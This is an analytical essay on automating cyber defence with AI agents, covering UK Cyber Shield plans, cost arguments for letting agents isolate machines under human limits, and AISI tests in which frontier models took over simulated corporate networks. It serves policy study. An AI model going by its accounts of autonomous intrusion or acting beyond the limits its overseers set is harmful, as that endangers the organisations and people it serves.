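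Even an action that the team rated well can do serious harm if the agent repeats it many times in a short period. If wrongly isolating one laptop costs £200, wrongly isolating 400 over two years costs £80,000. But a single error, such as the detection software mistaking a routine update for malware, could lead the agent to isolate 400 laptops in one morning. The company would stop working and lose more than £80,000. A limit of, say, ten isolations an hour would keep the number of laptops affected at once close to what the team assumed when it rated the action. The limit would also slow the agent down in a real outbreak, when an analyst would have to raise it.

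#### Advice that people act on

Mistakes in summarising threat reports, the task Chismon recommends automating first, can do harm even though the agent changes nothing itself. Suppose a threat report lists a flaw as affecting version 9 of a product "and all earlier versions", but the AI's summary mentions only version 9. The analyst finds that the company's servers run version 8 and closes the matter, leaving them open to attack.

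The expected cost of a bad summary is therefore the cost of the decision based on it, multiplied by the chance that the reader misses the error. Suppose one summary in 50 contains a serious error, the reader misses half of these, and each missed error leads to a £500,000 mistake. Each summary then has an expected cost of £5,000, which is 25 times the cost of wrongly isolating a laptop. Most summaries inform no such decision, so their expected cost is close to zero. The risk of the task depends on who uses the summary and for what, which a description of what the agent does doesn't include.

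AI summaries should be compared with what would happen without them. Analysts misread reports too, and many reports go unread because nobody has time. A summary with an occasional error may well be better than none. A team needs a rule for when to open the original, for example before anyone changes a live system or decides that a warning does not apply.

Such a rule may weaken as the summaries improve. The Australian centre lists misleading outputs, overreliance on AI and oversight fatigue among the risks, and tells buyers to ask vendors how they prevent automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer over one's own judgement. In one of its scenarios, a security operations centre uses AI to sort its alerts, and over time the organisation grows confident that the AI can suppress false positives. The Australian centre presents this as a success, and it may be, but an analyst who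 trusts the system no longer looks at what it suppressed, and so is less likely to notice if it starts to suppress real attacks. Checking a random sample of the suppressed alerts every week would take a few hours and give the team some chance of catching this.

### Keeping a record of what agents may do

Once a company has chosen which actions to automate, it needs to write them down. Zeltser cites a 2026 survey by SANS, a security training company, in which 41% of organisations said they used generative AI for security tasks under a strict policy, while 39% said they used it informally with no policy. He argues that without a record, a team has to reconstruct what its AI is allowed to do from tool settings, written procedures and the memory of whoever set them up.

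His matrix has one row for each security workflow in which a mistake would be costly or hard to reverse, including workflows where a person still approves everything. Each row records how independently the AI may take each kind of action, who answers for it, where a person can approve, override or roll back an action, what harm remains possible, and what would reopen the decision. An invented row for laptop isolation might look like this:

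- **Autonomy:** the agent may isolate standard office laptops without asking, up to ten an hour. It may only recommend isolating anything on the exceptions list.
- **Accountable person:** the head of security operations.
- **Gate:** the analyst on duty can reconnect any laptop, and must approve isolations above the limit.
- **Residual risk:** an employee loses up to half a day's work.
- **Reevaluation trigger:** the agent isolates a laptop that should have been on the exceptions list, or six months pass.

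Naming a person fits the NCSC's August guidance. DIGIT reported that the agency wanted named individuals or groups to be responsible for what agents do in higher-risk uses. Naming someone also solves part of the 02:40 problem in the payroll case, because the analyst on duty no longer has to work out who can authorise what.

The expiry date matters because all three quantities in the calculation change. A new model may raise or lower *p*. A laptop that was unimportant in March may run the warehouse by September, which raises *C*. *B* grows if intruders do more damage before an analyst arrives, and the step change in attackers' AI that the NCSC described in December makes that more likely. A company that set its thresholds in the spring might find that some actions it reserved for people are now worth automating, even if its agents have not improved.

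## The case for defence that acts at machine speed

Chismon's five factors measure the harm an agent could do by acting wrongly. People who want to give agents more authority sooner focus on the harm an intruder does while defenders wait for approval. They argue that if an intrusion can be completed in minutes, a defence that needs a person's approval will often act too late, however good its analysis. "Machine speed" here means that software acts faster than a person could review its actions.

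Some invented timings for the payroll case show why faster analysis may not be enough. Suppose the intruder needs 30 minutes to get from the clerk's account to the payroll server, and the alert appears after five. An analyst picks it up 20 minutes later, investigates for 15 and spends another ten finding a manager to approve the response. The team acts at minute 50, 20 minutes too late. If an agent investigates in two minutes but must wait for the analyst and the manager, the team acts at minute 37, which is still too late. An agent with permission to end the session can do so at minute seven.

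The wait for a human check gets longer as attacks multiply. An analyst who takes five minutes to check each proposed action can get through 12 an hour. If agents propose 30 an hour, the backlog grows by 18 an hour, and after four hours a new request waits six hours. The company could hire two more analysts, but an attacker can probably add agents more cheaply. Whitehouse raised a similar worry in mid-November, when he wrote that attackers' agentic tools were finding only well-understood weaknesses, but so fast and at such scale that they could overwhelm organisations without strong operational discipline.

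Waiting can also force a team into a more disruptive response, so a company that restricts its agents to avoid outages may end up with a worse one. At minute seven, ending one session or isolating one laptop may be enough. By morning, the intruder may have reached so many machines that the team has to shut down the whole network. If the shutdown costs £500,000 and wrongly isolating a laptop costs £200, an agent would have to wrongly isolate 2,500 laptops to cost as much as one shutdown.

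This is a good argument for quick containment, but it applies to fewer cases than its advocates sometimes suggest. Autonomy shortens only the delay after an alert, so it does little to stop an intruder who goes undetected for three weeks. It also matters much less if most intruders need days rather than minutes, so the argument depends partly on the evidence about attack speed. Scripts are just as fast as agents, so agents have the advantage only when the right response depends on an investigation that nobody could have scripted.

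### Who wants faster defence

The main advocates of machine-speed defence in government are Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, and Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer. The Cabinet Office used similar reasoning in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), warning that a major incident involving AI agents could develop faster and spread more widely than the incidents governments are set up to handle. The government is working with the NCSC and the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, on how to respond to such incidents.

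Security companies make the case more bluntly. Ted Miracco, chief executive of Approov, agreed with the NCSC that "human-speed defense can no longer stop machine-speed attacks" in a comment in CPO Magazine's *“Cyber Shield,” Britain’s Agentic AI Cyber Defense Project*. He also urged the government to cover mobile devices, which Approov protects.

In TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses*, the field chief technology officer of GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, makes the case at greater length. The article says attackers can run multi-stage attacks "with complete autonomy". In its main example, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted, AI agents did most of the work, but people still intervened at the critical decision points, so the campaign was not completely autonomous.

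GitLab has a commercial interest in this argument, since it is working with customers on agents that sort vulnerability reports and submit fixes. Its executive's proposal is more cautious than the headline. The agents would estimate the "blast radius" of each change, meaning how much it could break, and recommend how closely people should review it. Low-risk patches would go through quickly, and people would concentrate on the dangerous ones. This is close to Chismon's own advice, but an agent that underestimates the blast radius of a change also reduces the scrutiny that might have caught the error.

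Officials need money and partners for their programme, though they have no product to sell. Such interests are a reason to look for independent evidence of how fast attacks are, but they don't make the argument wrong.

### Three uses of frontier AI

AISI's researchers approached the subject from the attacker's side. They had found that AI agents were making rapid progress on realistic attack scenarios, and in the spring of 2026 they wrote a joint post with the NCSC on what the same progress could do for defenders. AISI listed three uses, which are easiest to tell apart in the payroll case:

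- **Hardening systems**, or removing weaknesses before anyone attacks. An agent might have found the old flaw in the company's VPN weeks before the intruder did.
- **Detecting and investigating threats.** An agent could connect the Lisbon sign-in, the forwarding rule and the connection to the payroll server.
- **Automating mitigation and response.** An agent could end the session or disconnect the server.

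The argument for acting at machine speed applies mainly to the third use, containment. Hardening happens before an intruder arrives, so waiting a day for approval usually does little harm, although the harm is greater if attackers find the same flaw that day. An agent can detect and investigate at full speed without authority over live systems. A team could therefore follow much of the joint post's advice and still require approval for every containment action.

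AISI said it wanted organisations to build foundations now that would help "retain a defender advantage" as AI improves. That assumes defenders are ahead, whereas GitLab's executive thinks attackers currently have the upper hand. If attackers are ahead, defenders have less time to prepare carefully and more reason to act sooner and accept some mistakes.

### From a speech to a plan

The government's largest commitment to machine-speed defence is Cyber Shield, which the NCSC is developing with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, outlined the idea in April 2026. In GCHQ's first annual lecture, at Bletchley Park on 27 May, Keast-Butler announced that GCHQ had drawn up a blueprint that would "hardwire cutting-edge agentic AI into machine-speed cyber defence". She also warned about Russian cyber attacks and sabotage, as reported in ThePrint's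 *Russia scaling up ‘hybrid activity’ against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026).

She gave few details, as The Stack's *GCHQ teases blueprint for agentic AI national cyber defense* noted the same day. The capability was to be operational within five years and to protect sectors such as energy, water, healthcare, transport and finance, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*.

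The NCSC published its plan on 7 July. The Stack's *The UK wants AI agents running “national-level” cyber ops* identified the writers as Haigh and a capability director known only as "Harry G." They argued that the need was urgent because work that once took attackers weeks, such as finding vulnerabilities, could now take minutes, and many organisations were not following good practice even before that. They also expected fully autonomous attacks, in which AI handles every stage of an intrusion, but SecurityWeek reported that they had not yet seen one on real systems.

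The design has two kinds of agent, named after the attacking and defending teams in security exercises. "Red" agents look for weaknesses, and "blue" agents watch for intruders, contain them and repair the damage. Both share what they learn. At the payroll company, a red agent would test the VPN and report the old flaw. If an intruder still got in, a blue agent would end the session and send the intruder's network address to agents at other organisations, which could block it before they were attacked.

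Haigh set out six functions that the system would need. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (2026) gives the fullest account of them:

- **Reliable and explainable AI**, which users trust to make significant changes to live systems in real time.
- **Federated agents**, which work for separate owners but can cooperate, over links that the designers have secured.
- **Vulnerability discovery and mitigation** on a scale that human staff could not manage.
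- **Coordinated detection and response**, in which agents contain threats that they learn about from one another.
- **National-level scanning** of important UK internet addresses, with the results combined to show how exposed the country is.
- **National-level mitigation**, such as automatically blocking web domains that are known to be malicious.

Automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not. According to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, the NCSC acknowledged that some of the functions need significant progress in research. The first function is probably the hardest, and the others depend on it whenever they involve changing a live system. Scanning is also risky because a combined record of the country's exposed weaknesses would be extremely useful to an attacker who stole it.

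### Who would control the agents

System owners, along with government bodies or regulators, would set limits on what the agents can do. For example, an energy company could let a blue agent isolate office laptops but never touch the equipment that controls a power station. This would keep decisions with people who know what each machine is for, which a central agency usually doesn't know.

It is less clear who would have final authority in a national emergency. Computer Weekly describes agents that could run operations on behalf of the UK or under the authority of individual organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* instead describes national operations under the organisations' control. The difference would matter if a national agent requested that a hospital disconnect a server and the hospital's agent rejected the request.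 If owners set the limits, the hospital's decision should stand, and the most cautious organisations would then limit the speed of the national response.

Cooperation also requires each agent to check who sent a warning. An attacker who could forge a warning might get hundreds of blue agents to block a legitimate service, causing an outage without breaking into any of the agents. This is presumably one reason Haigh wanted "trust infrastructure" beneath the agents.

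Automatic blocking shows both the appeal and the main danger of a national system. If one organisation identifies a malicious domain, the system can protect all the others within seconds, but it can spread an error just as quickly. Suppose 1,000 organisations each decide separately whether to block a domain, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly blocking a legitimate one. On average, ten will make the mistake. If one system with the same error rate decides for everyone, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 will wrongly block the domain, and otherwise none will. The average number of mistakes is the same, but the country can cope much more easily with ten organisations losing a payment service than with 1,000 losing it at once.

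Restricting the system to domains already known to be malicious should make errors much rarer than 1%. It also slows the system somewhat, because somebody or something must first establish that a domain is malicious.

### What practitioners doubted

Security practitioners mostly welcomed the plan in July but doubted that the government could deliver it. Michael Adjei of Illumio, a security company, told Computer Weekly that old systems and slow patching would keep defence from reaching true machine speed. He also asked whether public bodies could afford to run AI on this scale. His point about slow patching is a serious objection to the machine-speed argument, because a faster agent saves little time when most of the delay comes from agreeing on downtime.

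Kevin Marriott of Immersive, another security company, asked whether anyone would rank and fix the weaknesses that a large vulnerability scanner found, or whether the reports would "simply disappear into the abyss". He also asked how organisations would use the time that AI saved their staff.

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs was harsher, pointing out in CPO Magazine that nearly a third of government IT consists of outdated systems, according to the National Audit Office, and that half the vulnerable ones have no fully funded repair plan. He wanted money for these repairs alongside Cyber Shield, and predicted that defenders who wait for something to deploy "will keep waiting". Michael Jepson, who runs penetration testing at the security firm CybaVerse, objected that the organisations now suffering breaches mostly fail at basic measures, which is an argument about priorities more than about Cyber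 Shield itself.

SecurityWeek answered such critics by arguing that today's problems already have solutions, even if many organisations have not adopted them, whereas Cyber Shield is meant for future problems that have none yet. That is partly fair, but agents need accurate records of machines and accounts to act safely, so some of today's problems would also limit Cyber Shield. Pete Luban of AttackIQ thought advanced defence would achieve little while preventable weaknesses remained open, but that security teams could not wait for AI-driven attacks to mature before adapting. He expected the hardest part to be getting government and companies to share intelligence that others trust and can use.

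The NCSC had already conceded much of this. Haigh's post described "significant delivery challenges" and said that the government could not build or run the system alone. When CPO Magazine reported on the plan, the agency had not answered journalists' questions about when it would move from a blueprint to a working system. In September, Chismon told organisations not to wait for agentic defence to rescue them, which in effect answers Krell.

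### Money and progress since July

The NCSC planned to start with network defenders in government and critical sectors, testing agents where they could help most and soonest. Later it would move to products that companies could sell widely. It called this sequence "test, iterate, scale". It invited universities, infrastructure operators, AI developers and security companies to take part, but named no suppliers, budget or dates.

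The budget came on 24 October, when the government announced HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). It included £130 million for AI cyber defence, which Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, broke down as follows:

- **£60 million for the National Cyber Shield**, including a £25 million challenge fund for British AI and security companies.
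- **£70 million for a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre**, which will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy.

More than half the money therefore goes to a centre for finding weaknesses, which makes Marriott's question about who will fix them more pressing. Two government pilots had already helped to find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities, and ministers had decided to extend the pilots. These results are encouraging, but they provide little evidence about whether agents can contain an intruder safely.

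The government will also scope a regulatory sandbox for agentic security tools, which is a scheme for trying out new products under a regulator's supervision. This could help with the organisational problem that Chismon described, because a water company might be more willing to let an agent act if its regulator had agreed to the trial and its limits.

Stan observed that the Treasury's statement left out when the tools would be deployed and how far they would act without human oversight. In late November, Galbraith (2026), in *UK’s £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem*, still thought success would depend on execution as well as technology. By early December 2026, Cyber Shield had funding and a design but no public date for deploying agents that defend live systems on their own.

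### Whether the plan and the September advice conflict

In July, Haigh envisaged agents that could defend systems without necessarily needing a person to intervene, but in September Chismon wrote that a person has to weigh each defensive action. Taken literally, these positions are incompatible, because an agent cannot contain an intrusion at machine speed if a person must consider every step first.

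Haigh's plan and Chismon's advice fit together much better if advance approval counts, since owners in the plan would give it when they set limits for their agents. The order of work is also similar. Agents in Haigh's plan would first identify vulnerabilities and threats "before progressing towards automated remediation", according to Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input*. The first of Haigh's six functions, AI that users can trust to change live systems, is the problem that Chismon calls unsolved. Most plausibly, Haigh described the eventual goal and Chismon a first step towards it.

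A disagreement about pace may remain. In November, the NCSC warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, while GCHQ's target for a working national system was five years from May 2026. If both estimates are right, organisations could face such attacks for about two and a half years before the system is ready. Chismon would have them spend that time on traditional security. Someone persuaded by the machine-speed argument would also have them let their own agents take a few quick, reversible actions, such as isolating ordinary laptops. The five factors don't rule this out, and the benefits often outweigh the drawbacks.

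National blocking is harder to reconcile with the September advice. It has the widest reach of anything in the plan, which by Chismon's factors is a reason to introduce it late, but the government may want to introduce it early because it is technically simpler than autonomous repair. One compromise would be to send each new block to a few dozen organisations first and to the rest ten minutes later, unless something breaks. Most organisations would lose ten minutes of protection, but a bad block would be much less likely to reach them all.

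## The case for fixing basic security before adding AI

Haigh and Chismon may disagree about pace, but both expect agents to become an important part of defence. Marcus Hutchins thinks organisations can stop fast attacks without them. Hutchins is a security researcher who spent more than a decade analysing criminals' operations. In 2017 he stopped WannaCry, a program that copied itself from computer to computer and encrypted files for ransom. He made his case on 3 September 2026, less than three weeks before Chismon's post, in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*. (MalwareTech is his website.)

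Hutchins rejects security vendors' claims that AI is letting attackers move at machine speed and that only AI can stop them. He argues that fast automated attacks are decades old, that companies fail to stop much slower ones because their networks are badly set up, and that the remedies are well known and need no AI. His remedies are more convincing than his account of what attackers are doing, and they are compatible with more use of AI than he allows.

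### Fast attacks before AI

In 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program, infected a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours. In 2003 the SQL Slammer worm doubled the number of machines it had infected every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable machine within ten minutes. Language models are slow by comparison. Hutchins estimates that a model would take between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes to triage attack data as long as his essay.

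Hutchins acknowledges, though, that worms usually follow a fixed route, while the recent warnings are about AI that finds its own. In a typical ransomware attack on a company, criminals often get into the first computer through an automated campaign, and then one of them searches by hand for a way to control the whole network. Vendors expect AI to take over that search. Hutchins thinks a simple script could already do it on most networks, because the routes differ little from one company to the next. He thinks criminals haven't bothered because their attacks already succeed often enough.

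That is not very reassuring, because criminals who have had no need to automate could start as soon as defences improve or somebody gives them a free tool to do it. Hutchins's description of AI-automated attacks as "extremely rare" soon became outdated. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported on 24 November that the NCSC had seen this rise since September, affecting organisations in several sectors.

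Hutchins may also have underestimated the problem. A reply to him on the security blog flyingpenguin, *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, cites a case he left out, in which an amateur used consumer AI tools to breach at least fourteen companies. It also objects that readers can't check his private view of criminals' operations any more than a vendor's data.

Yet flyingpenguin endorses his remedies because it says they work whoever is right about AI. The NCSC's November post supports the view that the basics still work when attackers use AI. According to Martin, the agency wrote that best practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, and that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability.

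### Security teams as a substitute for security

Hutchins thinks a security operations centre should be the last line of defence, but many companies use it in place of sound underlying security. Executives find hardening a network slow, expensive and disruptive, so they look for something to buy instead. Some buy monitoring only to satisfy a cyber insurance form. Others switch on every alert their products offer and send them all to the analysts, who fall behind while the intruder keeps working. Hutchins thinks such a team is already a stop-gap, and that adding AI to it would add another.

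His main example is the theft of stored credentials. When a support technician signs in remotely to an employee's laptop, Windows may keep a hash (a scrambled form) of the technician's password in the laptop's memory. An intruder on that laptop can copy the hash and use it to sign in to other machines without learning the password. If the technician's account controls the whole network, the intruder may be able to take over the network from one infected laptop. A good analyst might notice the theft, but the company could have prevented it by keeping powerful accounts off ordinary laptops.

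Tests by CISA, the US government's cyber security agency, offer a little evidence for this. *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the agency's red teams gained domain-level control, which usually means control of the accounts across a network, at both organisations they attacked. One organisation's security team had detected and contained the initial intrusion, but the red team still gained control. Two organisations are a small sample, but the result fits Hutchins's view that catching an intruder once is not enough if the network has other ways in.

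### When faster triage helps

Hutchins's best argument is that faster triage won't stop an intruder if the rest of the response is too slow. After an alert, someone has to triage it, declare an incident, review it and then act. He cites the security company CrowdStrike's figure for 2025, when intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first compromised system (the "breakout time"). If remediation alone takes 30 minutes, the average intruder will reach other systems before it is finished, even if an AI triages the alert in milliseconds.

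The argument can be written as a simple condition. Let *t* be the time for triage, *r* the time from the end of triage to containment, and *b* the breakout time. If the alert appears as soon as the intruder arrives, the team wins the race when

*t* + *r* < *b*.

Faster triage therefore changes the result only if *r* is shorter than *b* and the old total was too long. The table below shows the effect of an AI cutting triage from 20 minutes to one when the breakout time is 29 minutes.

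| Time from triage to containment | Total with 20-minute triage | Total with one-minute triage | Effect of faster triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 25 minutes | 6 minutes | None: the team was already in time |
| 15 minutes | 35 minutes | 16 minutes | The team now wins |
| 30 minutes | 50 minutes | 31 minutes | None: the team is still too late |
| 2 days | 2 days 20 minutes | 2 days 1 minute | None |

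An AI triage tool is worth most to the company in the second row, which already acts fairly quickly once it knows an alert is real. The company in the last row would waste its money if it bought the tool to win this race. Hutchins probably has companies like the last one in mind when he says that getting from an alert to completed remediation can take days.

But 29 minutes is an average, and breakout times vary. Suppose ten intruders have breakout times of 2, 5, 8, 12, 18, 24, 33, 41, 57 and 90 minutes, which average 29. A company that takes 50 minutes in total to respond stops two of them. Cutting triage to one minute reduces the total to 31 minutes, and the company stops four. Faster triage doubles the number stopped, even though the company is still slower than the average intruder. Hutchins's example shows that instant triage may not be enough, but it doesn't show that instant triage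 is useless.

The company could get the same improvement by keeping its 20-minute triage and cutting the rest of the response from 30 minutes to 11. If it cut triage to one minute and the rest to five, it would stop eight of the ten. A minute saved in either stage has the same value, so the company should start with whichever is cheapest to shorten.

Faster triage can reduce the damage even when it comes too late to stop an intruder from spreading beyond the first machine. An intruder who has reached a second laptop has not yet encrypted the network, and a team that acts at minute 31 may have two machines to clean instead of 200.

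### Who is allowed to act

Hutchins writes that most of the delay occurs because many security teams do not control remediation. They can declare a critical incident within seconds but must then wait while other departments discuss what to do, and he writes that ransomware often strikes during this wait. Companies also hesitate to lock stolen credentials that an employee or service is still using, which lets the intruder move to another machine while analysts wipe the first.

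This supports Chismon's claim that the obstacle is mostly organisational. Hutchins reached the same conclusion by studying how criminals succeed, whereas Chismon started from what makes defensive work hard to automate. They also agree that defence is harder for an agent than attack, because its success is harder to confirm.

Chismon worries about the outage that a mistaken action could cause, whereas Hutchins thinks companies have put daily operations ahead of security for too long. He doubts that anything one employee could do in a few minutes would be worth the risk of losing the network, so he would authorise software in advance to isolate the employee's computer without asking anyone.

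### The defences Hutchins recommends

His list consists mostly of features that companies already own or can switch on:

- **Automatic quarantine** cuts a computer off from both the company network and the internet, and locks the user's credentials, when security software detects something that is almost never innocent, such as credential theft. Nearly all endpoint detection and response products, which watch individual computers for attacks, can isolate a machine.
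- **Credential Guard**, a Windows feature, keeps stored credentials in a protected area outside the main operating system, so an intruder who tries to copy them gets nothing useful.
- **LAPS**, the Windows Local Administrator Password Solution, gives each computer its own administrator password. Without it, companies often set up every machine with the same one, and an intruder who steals it can use it everywhere.
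- **Segmentation** uses firewall rules to stop computers from connecting to one another when they have no need to, which is true of most employees' machines.
- **Tighter privileges** mean that each account has only the access it needs, that the most powerful accounts never sign in to ordinary laptops, and that the company can replace any credential on command.
- **Assumed-breach tests** give a red team a foothold, such as an employee's laptop, and check whether it can reach what a real attacker would want. The aim is for the network's own defences or automatic rules to stop the red team before an analyst has to.

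Automatic quarantine already defends at machine speed, so Hutchins disagrees with Haigh less about speed than about whether a language model should make the decision. When an alert is rarely false, a fixed rule is faster than an agent and much easier to predict. By the earlier calculation, isolating an ordinary laptop is worthwhile even for much less reliable alerts.

Hutchins defends quarantine by saying that someone can always reconnect a computer, whereas "you can't un-ransom a network". This is convincing for most laptops, but his rule needs the same list of exceptions as an agent that is allowed to isolate computers.

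The other defences matter more to his argument because most of them do not depend on acting faster than the attacker. If a laptop holds no useful credentials and cannot connect to other machines on the network, an intruder gains little by moving faster. Patching does depend on speed, because a company that takes three weeks to patch a flaw is exposed to an attacker who can exploit it in two. AI that helps attackers exploit new flaws sooner therefore makes this part of basic security harder.

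The list falls short in the payroll case. The intruder signed in from Lisbon with the clerk's password. Such a sign-in is suspicious but often innocent, so a rule that acts only on near-certain alerts would not have fired. Segmentation might not have helped either, because the clerk needs the payroll server for her work. Patching the VPN would have closed the route the intruder used to steal her password. A passkey would have replaced the password with a cryptographic key on her own device, leaving no password to steal.

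If both had failed, someone would have had to piece the intrusion together from several inconclusive signals. An agent that could do that quickly would have been useful. Hutchins focuses on ransomware that starts from an infected computer, and his case against AI is weaker for intrusions like this one.

### Basics first or basics only

The Five Eyes intelligence agencies put basic security first but also support using AI. In their June statement (NSA, *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, 2026), they ask leaders to reduce their exposure to attack, patch faster, deal with unsupported systems, strengthen access control and prepare for incidents. They describe these actions as "not new" but urgent. They then say that defenders also need to use AI because attackers already do. Murray, of the University of Melbourne, responded that AI should add to the fundamentals, not replace them.

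This is more defensible than Hutchins's position. A company can switch on Credential Guard and also have an agent gather context for alerts, since the two jobs mostly need different people. His order of priorities still makes sense where money or attention is short, because fewer successful intrusions leave any security team, with or without AI, more time for each.

#### Companies have heard this advice before

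Agencies and consultants have urged basic hardening for years, and many organisations still have not done it. Good evidence for this comes from the Five Eyes agencies' admission that their list is old, the NCSC's complaint about cheap technology, and the National Audit Office's figures on outdated government IT. Barlet, whom SecurityBrief UK quotes on the Five Eyes advice, says organisations that hope to solve the problem by patching "couldn't keep up before AI" and will not keep up now. He wants them to treat a breach as inevitable, which is also the reasoning behind Hutchins's assumed-breach tests.

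The failure to harden systems shows that repeating the advice will not be enough, but not that buying AI would work better. A company that cannot agree on a firewall change will probably struggle to agree on which firewall changes an agent may make. If it buys an AI tool because that is easier than settling the question, it is doing what Hutchins complains about.

#### Old systems that nobody can patch

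Some systems are so old that their makers no longer issue fixes, and others run equipment that an organisation can rarely stop. Patching is therefore not always possible, and an AI agent cannot install a fix that does not exist. The usual answer is to isolate these systems. In December, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC advised organisations to plan to replace or remove any internet-facing system that they cannot scan, patch or monitor, and to assume until then that an attacker may already be inside it. The agency also wanted organisations to patch their remaining internet-facing systems within hours. For a hospital that depends on an old machine, isolation may be the only affordable option for years.

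#### AI could make the basics cheaper

AI may reduce the cost of the work that Hutchins wants done first. The best evidence for this comes from using AI to find software flaws, as in the two government pilots. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, Anthropic said in April that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of flaws previously unknown to the software's makers, and it offered the model to technology vendors so they could find and fix such flaws. After testing the same model, AISI urged organisations to put more effort into basic security and consider using AI to protect their systems.

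These results provide little evidence about how hard it is to segment a network or remove excessive privileges. An agent could probably map which machines connect to one another and draft the rules, but the machines' owners would still have to accept the risk of breaking something. Finding flaws faster also creates work for software makers' customers, who have to install each new patch. In the short run, AI may make basic security easier for software makers but harder for their customers.

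#### Good hardening may not be enough

Hutchins argues that proper defences can block nearly every path an attacker will try. He cited AISI's April test, in which Mythos Preview usually failed to take over even a deliberately weak network. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two newer models had broken into a much better secured network in every completed run. Constantin (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that this network followed many best practices. However, nobody was defending it, and KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC expects such attacks to be detectable. Even a well-secured company therefore needs a team that can notice an intruder and respond in time.

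## Are attacks becoming too fast for human defenders?

The case for machine-speed defence depends on the claim that intruders often finish before a person can approve a response. Hutchins replies that fast attacks are not new and that companies mostly lose to slower ones. Chismon's advice to begin with low-risk tasks works best if organisations still have time to begin slowly. This is a disagreement about facts, and people often confuse the three kinds of evidence on it: what AI models can do in tests, what attackers do with those models, and how long real intrusions take.

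By December 2026, AI agents could take over a fairly well secured test network, and attackers were using agents against governments and companies. Some intrusions were already too fast for a person to approve a response in time. But the agents needed hours to pass the hardest test, and the published figures on intrusion speed do not show that AI is why intrusions sped up. The evidence that AI lets attackers try more targets cheaply is stronger than the evidence that it makes each intrusion faster.

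### A test network with nobody defending it

AISI measures attacking skill on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the model starts without passwords and has to find weaknesses, steal credentials, move between machines and reach a protected database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps form nine milestones, so a model that fails to finish still gets credit for how far it went.

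In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first full takeovers. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed all the steps in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version had also completed Cooling Tower, a second range that includes industrial equipment, which the earlier version had failed to complete.

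Ten attempts are too few for close comparisons. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the newer version's real improvement may be much larger or smaller than the difference in scores. The scores also depend on how many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) each attempt can use. AISI allowed up to 100 million per attempt, and results were still improving at that limit, so a model that failed might have succeeded with more.

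The range had no active defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalised for setting off alerts. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which multiplies it by about 2.8 in a year. In February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which multiplies it by about 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, although AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more to test them on. A model with a "time horizon" of eight hours can do work that takes an expert eight hours, but the model itself may need ten minutes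 or two days, so the measure doesn't show how fast models work.

### Zero Energy and the "major step change"

The NCSC's December post on a "major step change" responded to results from a harder range, Zero Energy. AISI spent five months building it with help from SpecterOps, an American security company, and planted no route in. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the range as a fictional research company whose protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and security software on its computers. The models could reach the network but had no login for it. AISI told them to gain administrator control of the research division's Windows systems but did not say how.

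These are the main results from all three ranges:

| Range | Model | AISI's report | Full takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
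| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

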